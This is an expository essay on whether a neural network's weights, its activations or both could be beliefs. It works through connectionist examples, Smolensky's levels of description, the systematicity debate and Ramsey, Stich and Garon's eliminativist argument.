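# Which states of a neural network could be mental states: weights, activations and the test of causal laws

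## What the states of a network are and what it would take for one to be mental

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units and the connections between them. Small networks can learn to recognise faces or read text aloud, and the largest ones now produce fluent language. Connectionism is the movement in cognitive science that tries to explain intellectual abilities by means of such networks, and some of its followers hold that the mind itself is one. If they are right, or if an artificial network could have a mind, which of the network's states are its beliefs and desires? The two obvious candidates are the activity levels of its units, called activations, and the strengths of its connections, called weights. Activations change with whatever the network is processing, while weights store what it has learned. Philosophers have disagreed since the late 1980s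 about which of these, if either, could be a belief.

### Units, weights and the transition rule

A unit takes in numbers from other units, combines them into a single number, called its activation value, and passes that number on. The weight of a connection is a number that measures its strength. Activity in the sending unit tends to raise activity in the receiving unit if the weight is positive and to lower it if the weight is negative. A weight of zero is equivalent to having no connection.

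The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* sorts units into three classes. Input units take their values from outside the network, output units hold its results, and hidden units lie in between. Hidden units matter most to the question about beliefs because their role comes out of training, whereas the designer usually decides what the input and output units stand for.

To find its new activation value, a unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of the connection it came along and adds up the products. It then adds its bias, a constant of its own that makes it easier or harder to activate. Finally it applies a fixed function f to the total. This may be a simple threshold, or a smooth curve that keeps the result between two limits. For the whole network at once, let a(t) be the list of activation values at step t, let b be the list of biases, and let W be the table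 of weights, with the weight from unit j to unit i in row i and column j. Then

a(t+1) = f(W a(t) + b)

This is the transition rule. External input either fixes the values of the input units or is added to the sum as another term. An activation state is the list a(t) or any part of it, a weight state is the table W or any part of it, and a joint state combines the two. A network of 100 units has 100 activation values and up to 10,000 weights.

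The formula above follows the more common usage, in which the activation value is the result of applying f. The philosopher Litch (1996), in *Traditionalism and parallel distributed processing as qualitatively distinct models of the mind*, instead calls the weighted sum the "activation value" and the result of applying f the "output". ("Parallel distributed processing" is another name for connectionism.) She adds that the difference has no theoretical importance.

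A network of two units is enough to show how the rule works. Let both biases be zero, and let each unit take the value 1 if its summed input exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Unit 1 starts on and unit 2 starts off, so the activation state is (1, 0). Suppose the only connection runs from unit 1 to unit 2, with weight 1. Unit 1 receives no input and goes to 0. Unit 2 receives 1 × 1 = 1, which exceeds 0.5, and goes to 1. The next state is (0, 1). Suppose instead that the only connection runs from unit 1 to itself, also with weight 1. Unit 1 receives 1 and stays on, unit 2 receives no input and stays off, and the state remains (1, 0).

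| Only connection (weight 1) | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 to unit 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Unit 1 to itself | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

So the same activation state leads to different next states under different weights. The weights alone do not determine the next state either. Under the first set of weights, (1, 0) leads to (0, 1), but (0, 1) leads to (0, 0). Nobody disputes this arithmetic, but people disagree about what it implies about beliefs.

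The connection from unit 1 to itself is a loop, and networks with loops are called recurrent. A feed-forward network has no loops. Activity passes from the input units through the hidden units to the output units, and the same input always gives the same output. Present-day language models are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. They have many layers, each with its own weights, and they perform operations that the one-line formula leaves out, but each new set of activation values still depends on earlier activation values, the input and the weights.

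### Two time scales

Activation values change at every step of processing, while weights change during training, which adjusts them until the network does its task well. In the most common method, the weights start at random values. The trainer presents an example, compares the network's output with the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a network that learns to sort pictures of faces by sex. When the picture shows a man, the trainer adjusts the weights to raise the value of the "male" output unit and lower that of the "female" one. Such training typically takes hundreds of thousands of rounds.

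Litch works through one round of training by hand on a network of three units and six weights. For the input (1, 2), the network gives 0.8 where the right answer is −1.2. Five of the six weights then change, by amounts between 0.075 and 0.4, and on a second try the same input gives −1.0, which is much closer. The activation values from each try last only for that try, but the changes to the weights remain.

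Once training is over, a language model's weights usually stay fixed while it is in use. A fact can affect the model either through training, which changes the weights, or through the prompt, which changes only the activations. An experiment in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares the two. The experimenters trained a model on twenty facts, one after another, so that each fact produced a new set of weights. They then asked questions that did not state the fact, so any effect of the training had to lie in the weights. They also gave the original model, with its weights unchanged, the fact in the prompt together with the question, so the fact could affect the answer only through the activations. Someone who saw only a correct answer could not tell which of the two had happened, and might say in either case that the model knew the fact.

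A language model is normally trained once and then frozen, but there are exceptions. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports a case in which a model edits its own weights. A survey, *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), describes several methods that update a model during use. One keeps training the model to predict the next word while it reads a long text, so that the weights store some of what the text contains. Another has the model answer questions that have no answer key and derives a training signal from its answers. Weights should therefore be distinguished from activations by their role in the transition rule, not by whether they change in use. The rule takes both weights and activations as inputs and produces only new activations. Changing the weights requires a further rule, the learning rule.

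### Beliefs and their bearers

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be true. A belief need not involve reflection or strong conviction, and most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) reports that most contemporary philosophers treat belief as a propositional attitude, which is an attitude toward a proposition. The proposition is the content of the belief. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same content. Different attitudes can also share one content, as when one person hopes that it will rain and another fears that it will.

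An intentional state is a mental state that is about something. "Intentional" here does not mean "on purpose". Beliefs and desires are the standard examples, and people constantly use them to explain behaviour. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, explain Sydney's walk to the fridge by saying that she thought there was beer in it and wanted one. Her belief is about the fridge and its contents, and her desire is about a beer.

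The bearer of a content, which philosophers also call a vehicle, is the physical or computational state that has the content. In a car's fuel gauge, the bearer is the position of the needle, and the content might be that the tank is half full. Litch takes this example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who observed that the needle also indicates other things, such as the downward force on the bolts that hold the tank. Drivers read it as a measure of fuel because that is the function they have given it. A complete description of the needle would therefore not reveal what it represents. Similarly, if a network has beliefs, some of its numbers may be their bearers, but a complete list of the network's numbers would not reveal what the beliefs are about.

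A type is a kind of thing, and its tokens are the particular occurrences of it. If "milk" appears twice on a shopping list, the list contains two tokens of one word type. States also have types and tokens. Two neighbours who both believe that the shop is shut have two token beliefs of one type. In the second two-unit network above, a new token of the state type (1, 0) occurs at every step.

Lastly, a belief can be standing or occurrent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry thinks that plaid ties are hideous, though the thought seldom crosses his mind. When it does, his belief is occurrent. The rest of the time he still has the belief, in the way that salt is still soluble when it is dry, but it is a standing belief, which many writers call "dispositional". Mandelbaum and Ballarini set out a simple account of the difference, held by philosophers who take beliefs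 to be representations in the head. On this account, a belief is standing while its content is in storage and occurrent while its content is active, for instance in working memory.

Occurrent beliefs may turn out to be activation states and standing beliefs weight states, but this needs an argument. In the storage picture, an item sits in memory and the same item is later called up, but nothing in the transition rule copies a pattern out of W and into a(t). The weights affect which activation state comes next, and they do so for every input the network receives.

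### The test and the question

Beliefs and desires explain behaviour because they are regularly connected to it. Mandelbaum and Ballarini state the best-known regularity: someone who desires that P, and believes that doing Q will bring about P, will do Q, all else equal. In Litch's example, a person wants to drink some water and believes that there is a glass of water in front of her, so she drinks. The regularity has exceptions, since she may have just heard that the water is contaminated, so it is a ceteris paribus law, one that holds only under certain background conditions. But it does support claims about what would have happened otherwise. Had she believed that the glass was empty, she would not have picked it up to drink. It also identifies the states it connects by their content, meaning what the belief and the desire are about. A generalisation with these features is a mental causal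 law.

Litch turns this into a test called the causal-law criterion. A type of state is an intentional state type only if its tokens take part, or could take part, in mental causal laws. Such laws link a state, because of its content, to other mental states or to behaviour.

A network obeys a law, since its transition rule holds at every step and supports counterfactuals as well as any law of physics does. But this is not enough to pass the test, because the rule refers only to activation values, weights and biases, not to water or a glass. To pass, a state must have a content and must also lead to other contentful states, or to behaviour, in a regular way that can be stated in terms of that content. Suppose a pattern of activation appeared whenever the network received a sentence about water, but nothing further in the network or its output depended on it. An experimenter could use the pattern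 to detect talk of water, but it would not be a belief about water.

Some philosophers hold that a pattern of actual and potential behaviour is what makes someone a believer, and that internal states matter only because they sustain the pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this view with Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even though nobody knows what is in his head. Research on language models can take the same approach. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that highly capable models, unlike early ones, behave coherently enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts what they do. It left open whether beliefs must rest on a particular kind of internal state. The causal-law criterion applies to internal states,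 so predicting behaviour well is not enough by itself to show that a model meets it.

Litch considered the activity of the units, the weights, and both together, and she chose both together. A fourth answer is neither, which some might give because they conclude that networks of this kind have no beliefs. Others might say that these networks may well have beliefs, but that a belief belongs to the whole system and its behaviour, as it does with Rudolfo, and cannot be found in any list of numbers.

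## Where connectionists first put knowledge and laws, 1986 to 1988

In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland and their colleagues published a two-volume account of parallel distributed processing that became the main statement of connectionism. One of its central claims was that the networks keep only connection strengths, which allow patterns to be re-created, so a pattern exists nowhere in the network while it is inactive. Most earlier models of memory had assumed that the patterns themselves are stored.

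### Two memories in sixteen weights

A small network from the 1986 work, which links the sight of an object to its smell, shows how this is possible. Four units respond to sight and four to smell, and each sight unit connects to each smell unit, which makes sixteen weights. A smell unit's activation is the weighted sum of the sight units' activations.

The pattern (1, −1, −1, 1) represents the sight of a rose, and (−1, −1, 1, 1) represents its smell. The sight produces the smell if each weight is a quarter of the product of the activation values of the two units it connects. The same rule gives a set of weights for a grilled steak, with sight (−1, 1, −1, 1) and smell (−1, 1, 1, −1). Adding the two sets gives these weights into the second smell unit:

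| Weights into the second smell unit | From sight unit 1 | From sight unit 2 | From sight unit 3 | From sight unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose only | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Steak only | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With the combined weights, the sight of the rose gives this unit −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, and the sight of the steak gives it 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Both are correct, and the other three smell units come out right too. Yet at eight of the sixteen connections the two memories have cancelled out and left a weight of zero. No part of the table is the memory of the rose, and no part is the memory of the steak. (The recipe works this neatly only because the two sight patterns are uncorrelated. Similar patterns interfere with each other and need a better learning rule.)

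Another network in the same work held facts about 27 members of two fictional gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. In one run its designers left out the fact that a Jet called Lance was a burglar. When they activated the unit for his name, the units for his other properties became active, and these partly activated the units for other men who shared those properties. The men most like Lance were burglars, so the unit for "burglar" also became active. If the network believed that Lance was a burglar, and its weights held that belief, then the belief was held by many weights that had been set to record facts about other people.

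### Knowledge that no program reads

In a conventional computer, a record of Lance's age and occupation is stored in memory for a program to read. A programmer can change the record without changing the program, and a record that no program reads has no effect. Rumelhart and McClelland's networks have no separate program that reads the weights. The weights themselves determine how activity spreads, so a network that has the knowledge already processes things in a certain way. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, the cognitive scientist Smolensky (1988) describes the weights as the system's knowledge and, in the next sentence, compares them to the program of an ordinary computer.

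This makes it harder to say what a belief would be. On the older picture, a belief can be a stored sentence that the program uses as a premise on some occasions and ignores on others. But the weight table W is used in every transition, and in that respect it looks less like a cause than like part of the law by which causes work. The contrast is not perfect, because lasting conditions can also be causes, as the dryness of the wood is a cause of the fire. Still, someone who identifies beliefs with weights must say how one belief, and not all of them at once, could explain a particular action.

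Rumelhart and McClelland's best-known model, which learned to turn the sounds of English verbs into the sounds of their past tenses, raises the same difficulty. After enough training it added "-ed" to verbs it had never met and made childlike errors such as "camed", though it contained no statement of the rule. Smolensky used the model to explain why children who once said "went" start saying "goed". The connections that produce "went" also have to produce the past tenses of other verbs. When the learner meets many new regular verbs, those connections are no longer adequate, and they have to change before "went" comes back. So no fixed part of W is reserved for even a fact as simple as the past tense of "go".

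### Smolensky's exact and approximate laws

Smolensky agreed that knowledge lies in the connections, and asked at what level exact laws of thought hold. He distinguished a conceptual level, whose elements mean roughly what words mean, from a subconceptual level, whose elements are the activities of single units. In the past-tense model, a unit stands for something like "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", a feature of speech sounds that few speakers could name. An ordinary concept corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. (Litch later had to choose whether content belongs to the units or only to the patterns.) According to Smolensky, complete and precise laws generally hold only between units, and a description in ordinary concepts will be incomplete, informal or only roughly true.

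Smolensky used coffee as an example. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup with coffee in it should leave the pattern for coffee, which will include features such as hot liquid, a burnt smell and brown liquid touching porcelain. The same procedure for a can of coffee, or a man with coffee, leaves a different pattern. These patterns are similar but not identical, and Smolensky held that the network treats them in similar ways because they resemble each other. A law about coffee would therefore have to cover a family of activation states with no sharp boundary.

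In one special case the conceptual level does have exact laws. Smolensky states the result without the proof, which is short. Suppose every unit simply adds up its weighted inputs, so that a(t+1) = W a(t). Choose a set of patterns p₁ to pₙ such that every activation state is a mixture of them in exactly one way:

a = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + cₙpₙ

W acts on each term of a sum separately, so the next state is c₁Wp₁ + c₂Wp₂ + … + cₙWpₙ. Each Wpₖ is again a fixed mixture of the patterns. The new amounts therefore follow from the old ones by a rule of the same form, c(t+1) = M c(t), where the table M gives how strongly each pattern promotes each of the others. Laws between patterns are then as exact as laws between units. But networks of this kind can compute very little, so useful ones pass each sum through a threshold or a curve f. Applying f to a sum does not in general give the sum of f applied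 to its parts, so the laws between patterns become approximate.

In this derivation, the laws connect patterns, which are activation states. The numbers in M come from the weights, W, so retraining the network changes which laws hold for the patterns. This fits Smolensky's usage, in which a mental state is "a pattern of activity" and the weights are knowledge.

He was cautious about how far this went, writing that the networks of his day "lack anything that could justly be called an intentional psychology". Litch complains that he explains neither how states with content could arise in a network nor how network states relate to cognitive ones. That is a little harsh, since he does propose that a system's internal states represent its surroundings correctly to the extent that the system meets its goals in a wide range of conditions. But he adds that a failure cannot generally be traced to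 any one state. His proposal therefore gives a test of how well a whole system represents the world, but does not settle what a single pattern is about.

### Newtonian thoughts in a quantum system

Smolensky compared the relation between the two levels to that between quantum and Newtonian mechanics. In his view, models of the mind that use symbols and rules are like Newtonian mechanics. Newton's laws are an excellent approximation for ordinary objects but fail for very small ones. Quantum mechanics covers both and explains why Newton's laws work where they do.

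He illustrated this with a network that answers questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistor increases. One set of units represents the changes in current, voltage and resistance, and each unit in a second set represents one physically possible combination of those changes. Ohm's law (voltage equals current times resistance) is spread over many units of the second set and their connections, and isn't written as a statement anywhere in the network. The designers set the connections by hand. Given a well-posed problem and unlimited time, the network always reaches the right answer, as if it had the law written inside it. It makes mistakes if it has too little time, and if the information is contradictory, it settles into a state that satisfies as many constraints as possible, even if that means violating Ohm's law.

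If minds work like this, laws about beliefs and desires belong to the Newtonian level and would hold well under some conditions but break down under others. That alone does not make them fail the causal-law criterion, which allows for ceteris paribus laws. Newton's laws also have a limited range, and they support counterfactuals within it. Exceptions to laws about beliefs and desires are usually explained by another belief. For instance, somebody who wants water may leave the glass alone because they believe the water is contaminated. But on Smolensky's account, some exceptions would have no such explanation, because their causes lie among units whose contents are not the contents of any belief.

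Smolensky expected the approximation to be best when people consciously follow a rule. The pattern that encodes the rule has to stay active long enough to be interpreted, and a description in ordinary concepts can be reasonably precise. With practice, the weights come to produce the answer directly and no such stable pattern forms. So a novice working through a rule would fit the laws of ordinary psychology better than an expert who just sees the answer.

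Another of Smolensky's examples allows a less favourable reading. A network with 40 units for the features of rooms behaves as if it had a general idea of a bathroom, although no unit stands for bathrooms. Smolensky calls talk of such ideas useful but allows that it may be "merely metaphorical". If talk of beliefs were also only metaphorical, there might be no real types of mental state for mental laws to connect. Smolensky later defended belief against that conclusion.

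### The argument from systematicity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn replied to connectionism in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They agreed with connectionists that there are mental states that represent things, but argued that the two sides differ over structure. On the view they called Classical, which is the language of thought hypothesis, a thought is built from symbols much as a sentence is built from words, and mental processes respond to the way the parts fit together.

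Their main evidence was that thought is systematic, in that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. On the Classical view, this is expected because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different order.

Networks seemed to have no such explanation. Von der Malsburg (2023), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism and the Brain*, reviews the options Fodor and Pylyshyn considered. Suppose thinking that John loves Mary consists in having three active units, labelled "John", "loves" and "Mary". The thought that Mary loves John would activate the same three. Separate units for "Mary as lover" and "Mary as loved one" remove that confusion, but the two units share only a word in their labels, and labels have no effect on processing. Separate units also don't help with two thoughts at once, because "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would activate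 exactly the same units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". A separate unit for every whole sentence would avoid the ambiguity but require an absurd number of units.

This leaves connectionists with a dilemma, which *Connectionism and the language of thought* describes and then disputes. If networks merely associate unstructured representations, they can account for little of cognition. If their representations are structured, they show only how a Classical mind is implemented, much as a wiring diagram shows how a computer runs its software.

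Smolensky answered that the first half applies only to networks with one unit per item. His own patterns do have parts, as the coffee example shows. He also rejected the second half, because a network that merely implemented symbols would obey exact laws at the conceptual level, and he denied that such laws exist. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, similarly pointed to the many attempts to build structured representations in networks. But Smolensky admitted that many difficult problems remained. His parts change with their surroundings, so they are parts only in a loose sense, and Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly ask why a mind made of them should be systematic as a rule rather than only occasionally.

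Since then, networks have become very good at these tasks. Von der Malsburg observes that the networks behind language models translate by using structural analogies between sentences, and he suggests that they combine ideas from both camps. Their success refutes the claim that networks cannot handle such structure, but it does not show whether they do so by implementing symbols.

### Whether systematicity favours weights or activations

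For Fodor and Pylyshyn, psychological laws apply to structured symbols, and a network's numbers matter only insofar as they realise those symbols. The same symbol can be stored in memory and later used, so a standing belief and an occurrent one can be states of a single type. Smolensky has to say that the laws connect patterns of activity, and only approximately. His networks store no copy of the pattern, so he must identify a standing belief with either the weights or a disposition to form the pattern. Neither side gave this choice much attention at the time. A later review of the debate, Corbí's *Classical and Connectionist Models* (1993), lists patterns of connectivity and patterns of activation together as the states of a connectionist system.

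Structure in a network's activations is not enough for systematic reasoning, which also depends on the weights. Systematicity therefore does not decide between activations and weights as candidates for mental states. A network could have one bank of units for the person who loves and another for the person loved, with the same pattern standing for John in either bank. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would then both be possible activation states, and they would share their parts. One set of weights might take the network from "John loves Mary" to "somebody loves Mary", and from "Mary loves John" to "somebody loves John". Another set might draw the first conclusion but produce only noise from "Mary loves John". The same two activation states can occur with either set of weights, but the network reasons systematically only with the first.

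Even if a network's systematicity depends on its weights, it doesn't follow that the weights are part of the thought. A Classical computer can hold both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" in memory and run a program that crashes on one of them. Whether the computer is systematic depends on its program, but nobody infers that the program is one of its beliefs. Stored beliefs could also be required to be systematic: if training can teach a network that John loves Mary, it should also be able to teach it that Mary loves John. That is a condition on the learning rule, and a network could meet it whether or not the resulting weights count as beliefs. Whichever states carry the content of thoughts will have to fit together systematically, but both weights and activations can be held to that standard.

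## The 1990 argument that some networks hold no beliefs

If a network spreads all its information over all its weights, perhaps none of its states is a belief. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued for this conclusion about one family of networks in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They added that if human memory works the same way, people have no beliefs either. This view is a form of eliminativism, which holds that the things some theory describes do not exist. Almost everyone is an eliminativist about witches and about phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. Ramsey and colleagues assumed that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is also a theory, known as folk psychology, and could turn out to be as wrong as phlogiston theory.

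Ramsey, Stich and Garon defended only the conditional claim that if human memory works like these networks, there are no beliefs. They thought it was too early to tell whether memory does work this way. A reader who trusts connectionism can use the claim to argue that there are no beliefs, while a reader who finds that absurd can use it to argue against connectionism. Because of this second use, Ramsey, Stich and Garon expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to like the argument.

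### Beliefs that act one at a time

The argument depends on a cluster of folk-psychological claims that Ramsey and colleagues called propositional modularity: beliefs and other propositional attitudes are functionally discrete, have content, and cause other attitudes and behaviour.

Content matters because common sense explains a belief's effects by what the belief is about. Someone who believes that mountain snow delays the train, and then hears that it has snowed in the mountains, will typically expect the train to be late. This generalization is a mental causal law, as defined earlier.

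"Functionally discrete" means that a person can gain or lose one belief while the rest stay the same. For example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He could not have had that belief without knowing something about cars and keys, but once he has that background, he can gain or lose the belief on its own. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts this claim with one qualification. Beliefs probably come and go in small clusters, because if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something.

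Discrete beliefs and desires can also cause behavior separately. Alice wants to send some e-mail and also wants to talk to her research assistant. She believes she can do both at her office, so she goes there. On the common-sense view, she may have gone because of either desire or both, and there is a fact about which. She may have gone only because she wanted to see her assistant, even if she might otherwise have gone to send the e-mail.

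The other case concerns inference. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would be enough for him to infer that the butler is lying, and he may have used only one of them or both.

A year later, Stich explained in *Do True Believers Exist?* why we can't always tell which belief caused Clouseau's inference by asking what he would have concluded without one of them. Suppose only the belief about the train caused the inference. Without that belief, Clouseau might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion anyway. So common sense seems to require two states, one of which can be active while the other is idle.

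Most earlier models of memory met this requirement. In a semantic network, which is a labelled diagram rather than a neural network, each proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one proposition without changing the others. It also makes sense to ask which nodes a given search activated, and a search may well end without activating the node for "cats have paws".

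### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues limited their argument to networks that spread information about any one proposition widely over the weights and biases, and in which no hidden unit stands for anything in particular. They also required that the network be offered as a theory of the mind competing with other psychological theories. A network offered only as an account of how the brain implements another psychological theory would not count against the existence of beliefs, because that theory might include them.

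To show what such a network is like, they built one. Network A is a feed-forward network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Its task is to judge whether simple statements about dogs, cats and fish are true. Eight input units encode the animal and eight encode the property. An output near 1 counts as "true" and an output near 0 as "false". They trained it on 16 propositions, ten true and six false, until it gave more than 0.9 for every true one and less than 0.1 for every false one. These are some of the codes:

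| Proposition | Animal code | Property code | Correct answer | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | True | Both networks |
| Dogs have legs | 11000011 | 00111100 | True | Both networks |
| Dogs have scales | 11000011 | 00110000 | False | Both networks |
| Dogs have fins | 11000011 | 00001100 | False | Both networks |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | False | Both networks |
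| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | True | Both networks |
| Fish have fins | 11110000 | 00001100 | True | Both networks |
| Fish have eggs | 11110000 | 11001000 | True | Network B only |

The codes can be used to prove that the network needs its hidden units. The code for "legs" is the sum of the codes for "scales" and "fins". Without hidden units, the output would simply rise with one weighted sum. If "scales" adds s to that sum and "fins" adds f, then "legs" adds s + f. For dogs, adding s or f alone must leave the sum low, while adding both must make it high, so s and f must both be positive. For fish, adding s or f alone must make the sum high, while adding both must leave it low, so s and f must both be negative. No set of weights can meet both conditions. The hidden units therefore have to make the effect of a property depend on the animal, which is one reason no single connection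 carries the information that fish have fins.

When Network A receives the code for "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values (21, 75, 73, 12), presumably in hundredths, and it outputs "true". It also did well on propositions that were not in its training set. The training set labelled as true the propositions that dogs and cats both have fur, paws and fleas, and that dogs have legs, but it omitted "Cats have legs". The network classified this proposition as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

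Network B had the same design as Network A and was trained the same way, but with a seventeenth proposition added, "Fish have eggs." Its weights differ from Network A's in many places. Anyone could point to the added node in a semantic network, but Ramsey and colleagues held that there is no sensible answer to the question of which part of Network B encodes the new proposition.

Ramsey and colleagues seem to have trained Network B separately rather than adding a fact to the finished Network A. Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same 16 propositions would also tend to end up with different weights. The differences between A and B therefore do not show where, or how widely, the seventeenth proposition is stored. However, one of the two arguments that Ramsey and colleagues drew from the networks requires only that networks can store the same facts in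 different weights, which the comparison does show.

### No answer to the question of which belief was active

Many weights, biases and hidden units contribute to each answer Network A gives, and each of them also helps encode other propositions. No part of the network encodes only "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues argue that it therefore makes no sense to ask whether the representation of that proposition played a causal role in a particular answer. Folk psychology presumes that there is generally a fact about which of Clouseau's beliefs was causally active, and in a network like this there would be no such fact.

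A person who had never considered whether cats have legs might infer that they do from the fact that cats have paws, or from the likeness between cats and dogs. Common sense supposes that the person reasoned in one of these ways or both. When Network A answered the same question, its answer came from weights that all 16 propositions had helped to shape. An experimenter could retrain the network without "Dogs have legs" and see whether the answer changed, but a change would show only that the proposition had mattered during training, not that a stored belief about dogs was active when the network answered.

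The step from "no separate part" to "no causal role" is open to dispute. Egan, one of the critics who replied in the next few years, accepted that such networks have no separate part for each proposition but denied that a representation needs one to have effects. Also, Network A classifies propositions as true or false one at a time, starting afresh with each, so it never passes from one thought to another as Clouseau does. Its failure to distinguish two routes to a conclusion may be due partly to its task rather than to how it stores information.

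### Nothing in common among networks that agree

The other argument is about types of belief rather than what happens on one occasion. It uses the notion of a projectable predicate, one that is fit for use in law-like generalisations. For example, "is made of copper" is projectable because finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives some reason to expect that the next will. The predicate "is in this drawer" is not projectable, since the things in a drawer may have nothing else in common.

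Folk psychology treats "believes that dogs have fur" as projectable, and so did the older psychology of memory. Psychologists who tested semantic networks assumed, for instance, that people who hear that the policeman arrested the hippie will remember, with some probability, that the policeman arrested the hippie. They took this to be a law about everyone with that memory, however else they differed.

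Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur. A network trained on a few more or a few fewer propositions would also store it, but with different weights. Ramsey and colleagues argued that the indefinitely many such networks share no projectable feature that connectionist theory can describe. From the modeller's point of view, they are a "chaotically disjunctive set", like the things in the drawer. Ramsey and colleagues credit Fodor with suggesting this way of making the point.

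If the systems that believe that dogs have fur share no projectable property, there can be no law about that belief, so the belief type fails the causal-law test that Litch later proposed.

The networks all output "true" when given the code for "Dogs have fur". To keep their conclusion, Ramsey and colleagues have to say either that this shared property is not projectable or that a disposition to give the right answer is not enough to count as a belief. They also compared the networks mainly by their weights and did not search systematically for subtler similarities, for instance in how the hidden patterns for different propositions relate to one another.

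Someone might also object that a predicate can be projectable in one science even when a more basic science finds no single kind behind it. Psychology might have laws about the belief that dogs have fur even if no description of weights picks out all the networks that hold it. Ramsey and colleagues can reply that they require the network itself to be the psychological theory, which leaves no separate psychological level at which the missing laws might hold. But their conclusion then depends heavily on a choice about how to interpret the network, which its weights and activations cannot settle.

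### Why patterns and dispositions were not enough

Several philosophers and cognitive scientists had suggested other places to look for beliefs. One proposal was to identify the belief that dogs have fur with the pattern of activation in the hidden units, (21, 75, 73, 12). Each proposition produces its own pattern, which can be treated as a point in four-dimensional space, so the patterns at least seem discrete.

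Ramsey and colleagues replied that patterns of activation do not last as beliefs do. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they were probably not thinking about it today until they read this sentence. People hold many such beliefs at once, but a network has at most one pattern of activation at a time. Network A has the pattern for "Dogs have fur" only while that proposition is its input.

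This is a strong objection to treating activation states as standing beliefs, but it leaves open whether they could be occurrent ones. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) places occurrent attitudes in a network's activations and dispositional ones in its weights. Treating Network A's hidden patterns as beliefs has another problem, which Ramsey and colleagues do not mention. The network also produces a hidden pattern for "Fish have legs", which it classifies as false. So having the pattern for a proposition is more like considering it than believing it.

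The next suggestion was that a standing belief is a disposition to produce an activation pattern. Network A is disposed to produce (21, 75, 73, 12) on receiving "Dogs have fur" even while it is processing something else. Dispositions last, and a network can have many at once. But Ramsey and colleagues argued that these dispositions are not discrete causes. The same weights underlie them all, so when the network responds to one proposition, there is no obvious sense in which its dispositions to respond to others do or do not contribute. If Clouseau's mind were like this, his belief about the train could not be active while his belief about the hotel was idle.

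Ramsey and colleagues had most trouble with the objection that the network might store propositions separately in some way nobody had noticed. A computer running a word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over its memory, so that a casual look would not reveal where the sentence is. Yet someone who knew the system well enough could erase that sentence and leave the others untouched. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they had no argument that came close to ruling out such storage in the network, and that discovering it would seriously undermine their case. They thought it was up to the critics to show that it was likely.

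Their own example partly meets the critics' standard. The code for "Fish have eggs" switches on the first two input units of the property code, which are off for all the other propositions. The eight weights from those two units to the hidden units therefore have no effect on the outputs for the other 16 propositions. Someone could adjust these weights until "Fish have eggs" produced the same hidden pattern as "Fish have legs". Network B would then output "false" for "Fish have eggs" and exactly the same outputs as before for the other 16 propositions.

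That falls well short of finding a discrete belief, because the original answer about eggs also depended on many other weights. The trick works only because of an accident in the coding. Each of the other 16 propositions shares all its active input units with others, so nothing as simple would work for them. But the trick does show that being able to change one answer alone is weaker evidence of discrete storage than the word-processor comparison suggests. This also matters for later attempts to edit single facts in language models.

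### From missing structures to missing beliefs

Critics also objected that Networks A and B were toy models. They doubted that such networks could learn thousands of propositions, and pointed out that Henry can learn where the keys are by being told once, whereas a network needs extensive retraining. Ramsey and colleagues answered that this did not refute their claim, because it was conditional. If networks of this kind are a bad theory of memory, the "if" part is false, and a conditional with a false "if" part is true. That is correct in elementary logic, but we would learn nothing about beliefs from a conditional that was true only for that reason, so the claim is interesting only if memory might work this way.

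Beliefs could exist even if the common-sense theory of them is badly wrong, so the argument needs another step. Ptolemy, for example, was wrong about how the planets move, but the planets he described were real. Ramsey and colleagues distinguished changes of theory that keep the old objects, or reduce them to new ones, from changes that discard them. Smolensky had compared connectionism to quantum mechanics, which arguably kept the objects of Newtonian physics. Ramsey and colleagues thought heat was a better comparison. Scientists once explained it by a fluid called caloric and now explain it by the motion of molecules. The motion is so unlike the fluid that it made more sense to say that caloric does not exist than that caloric is motion. Ramsey's group admitted that there is no precise measure of how different the new objects must be before the old ones should be discarded, and that the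 verdict on beliefs would be a judgment call.

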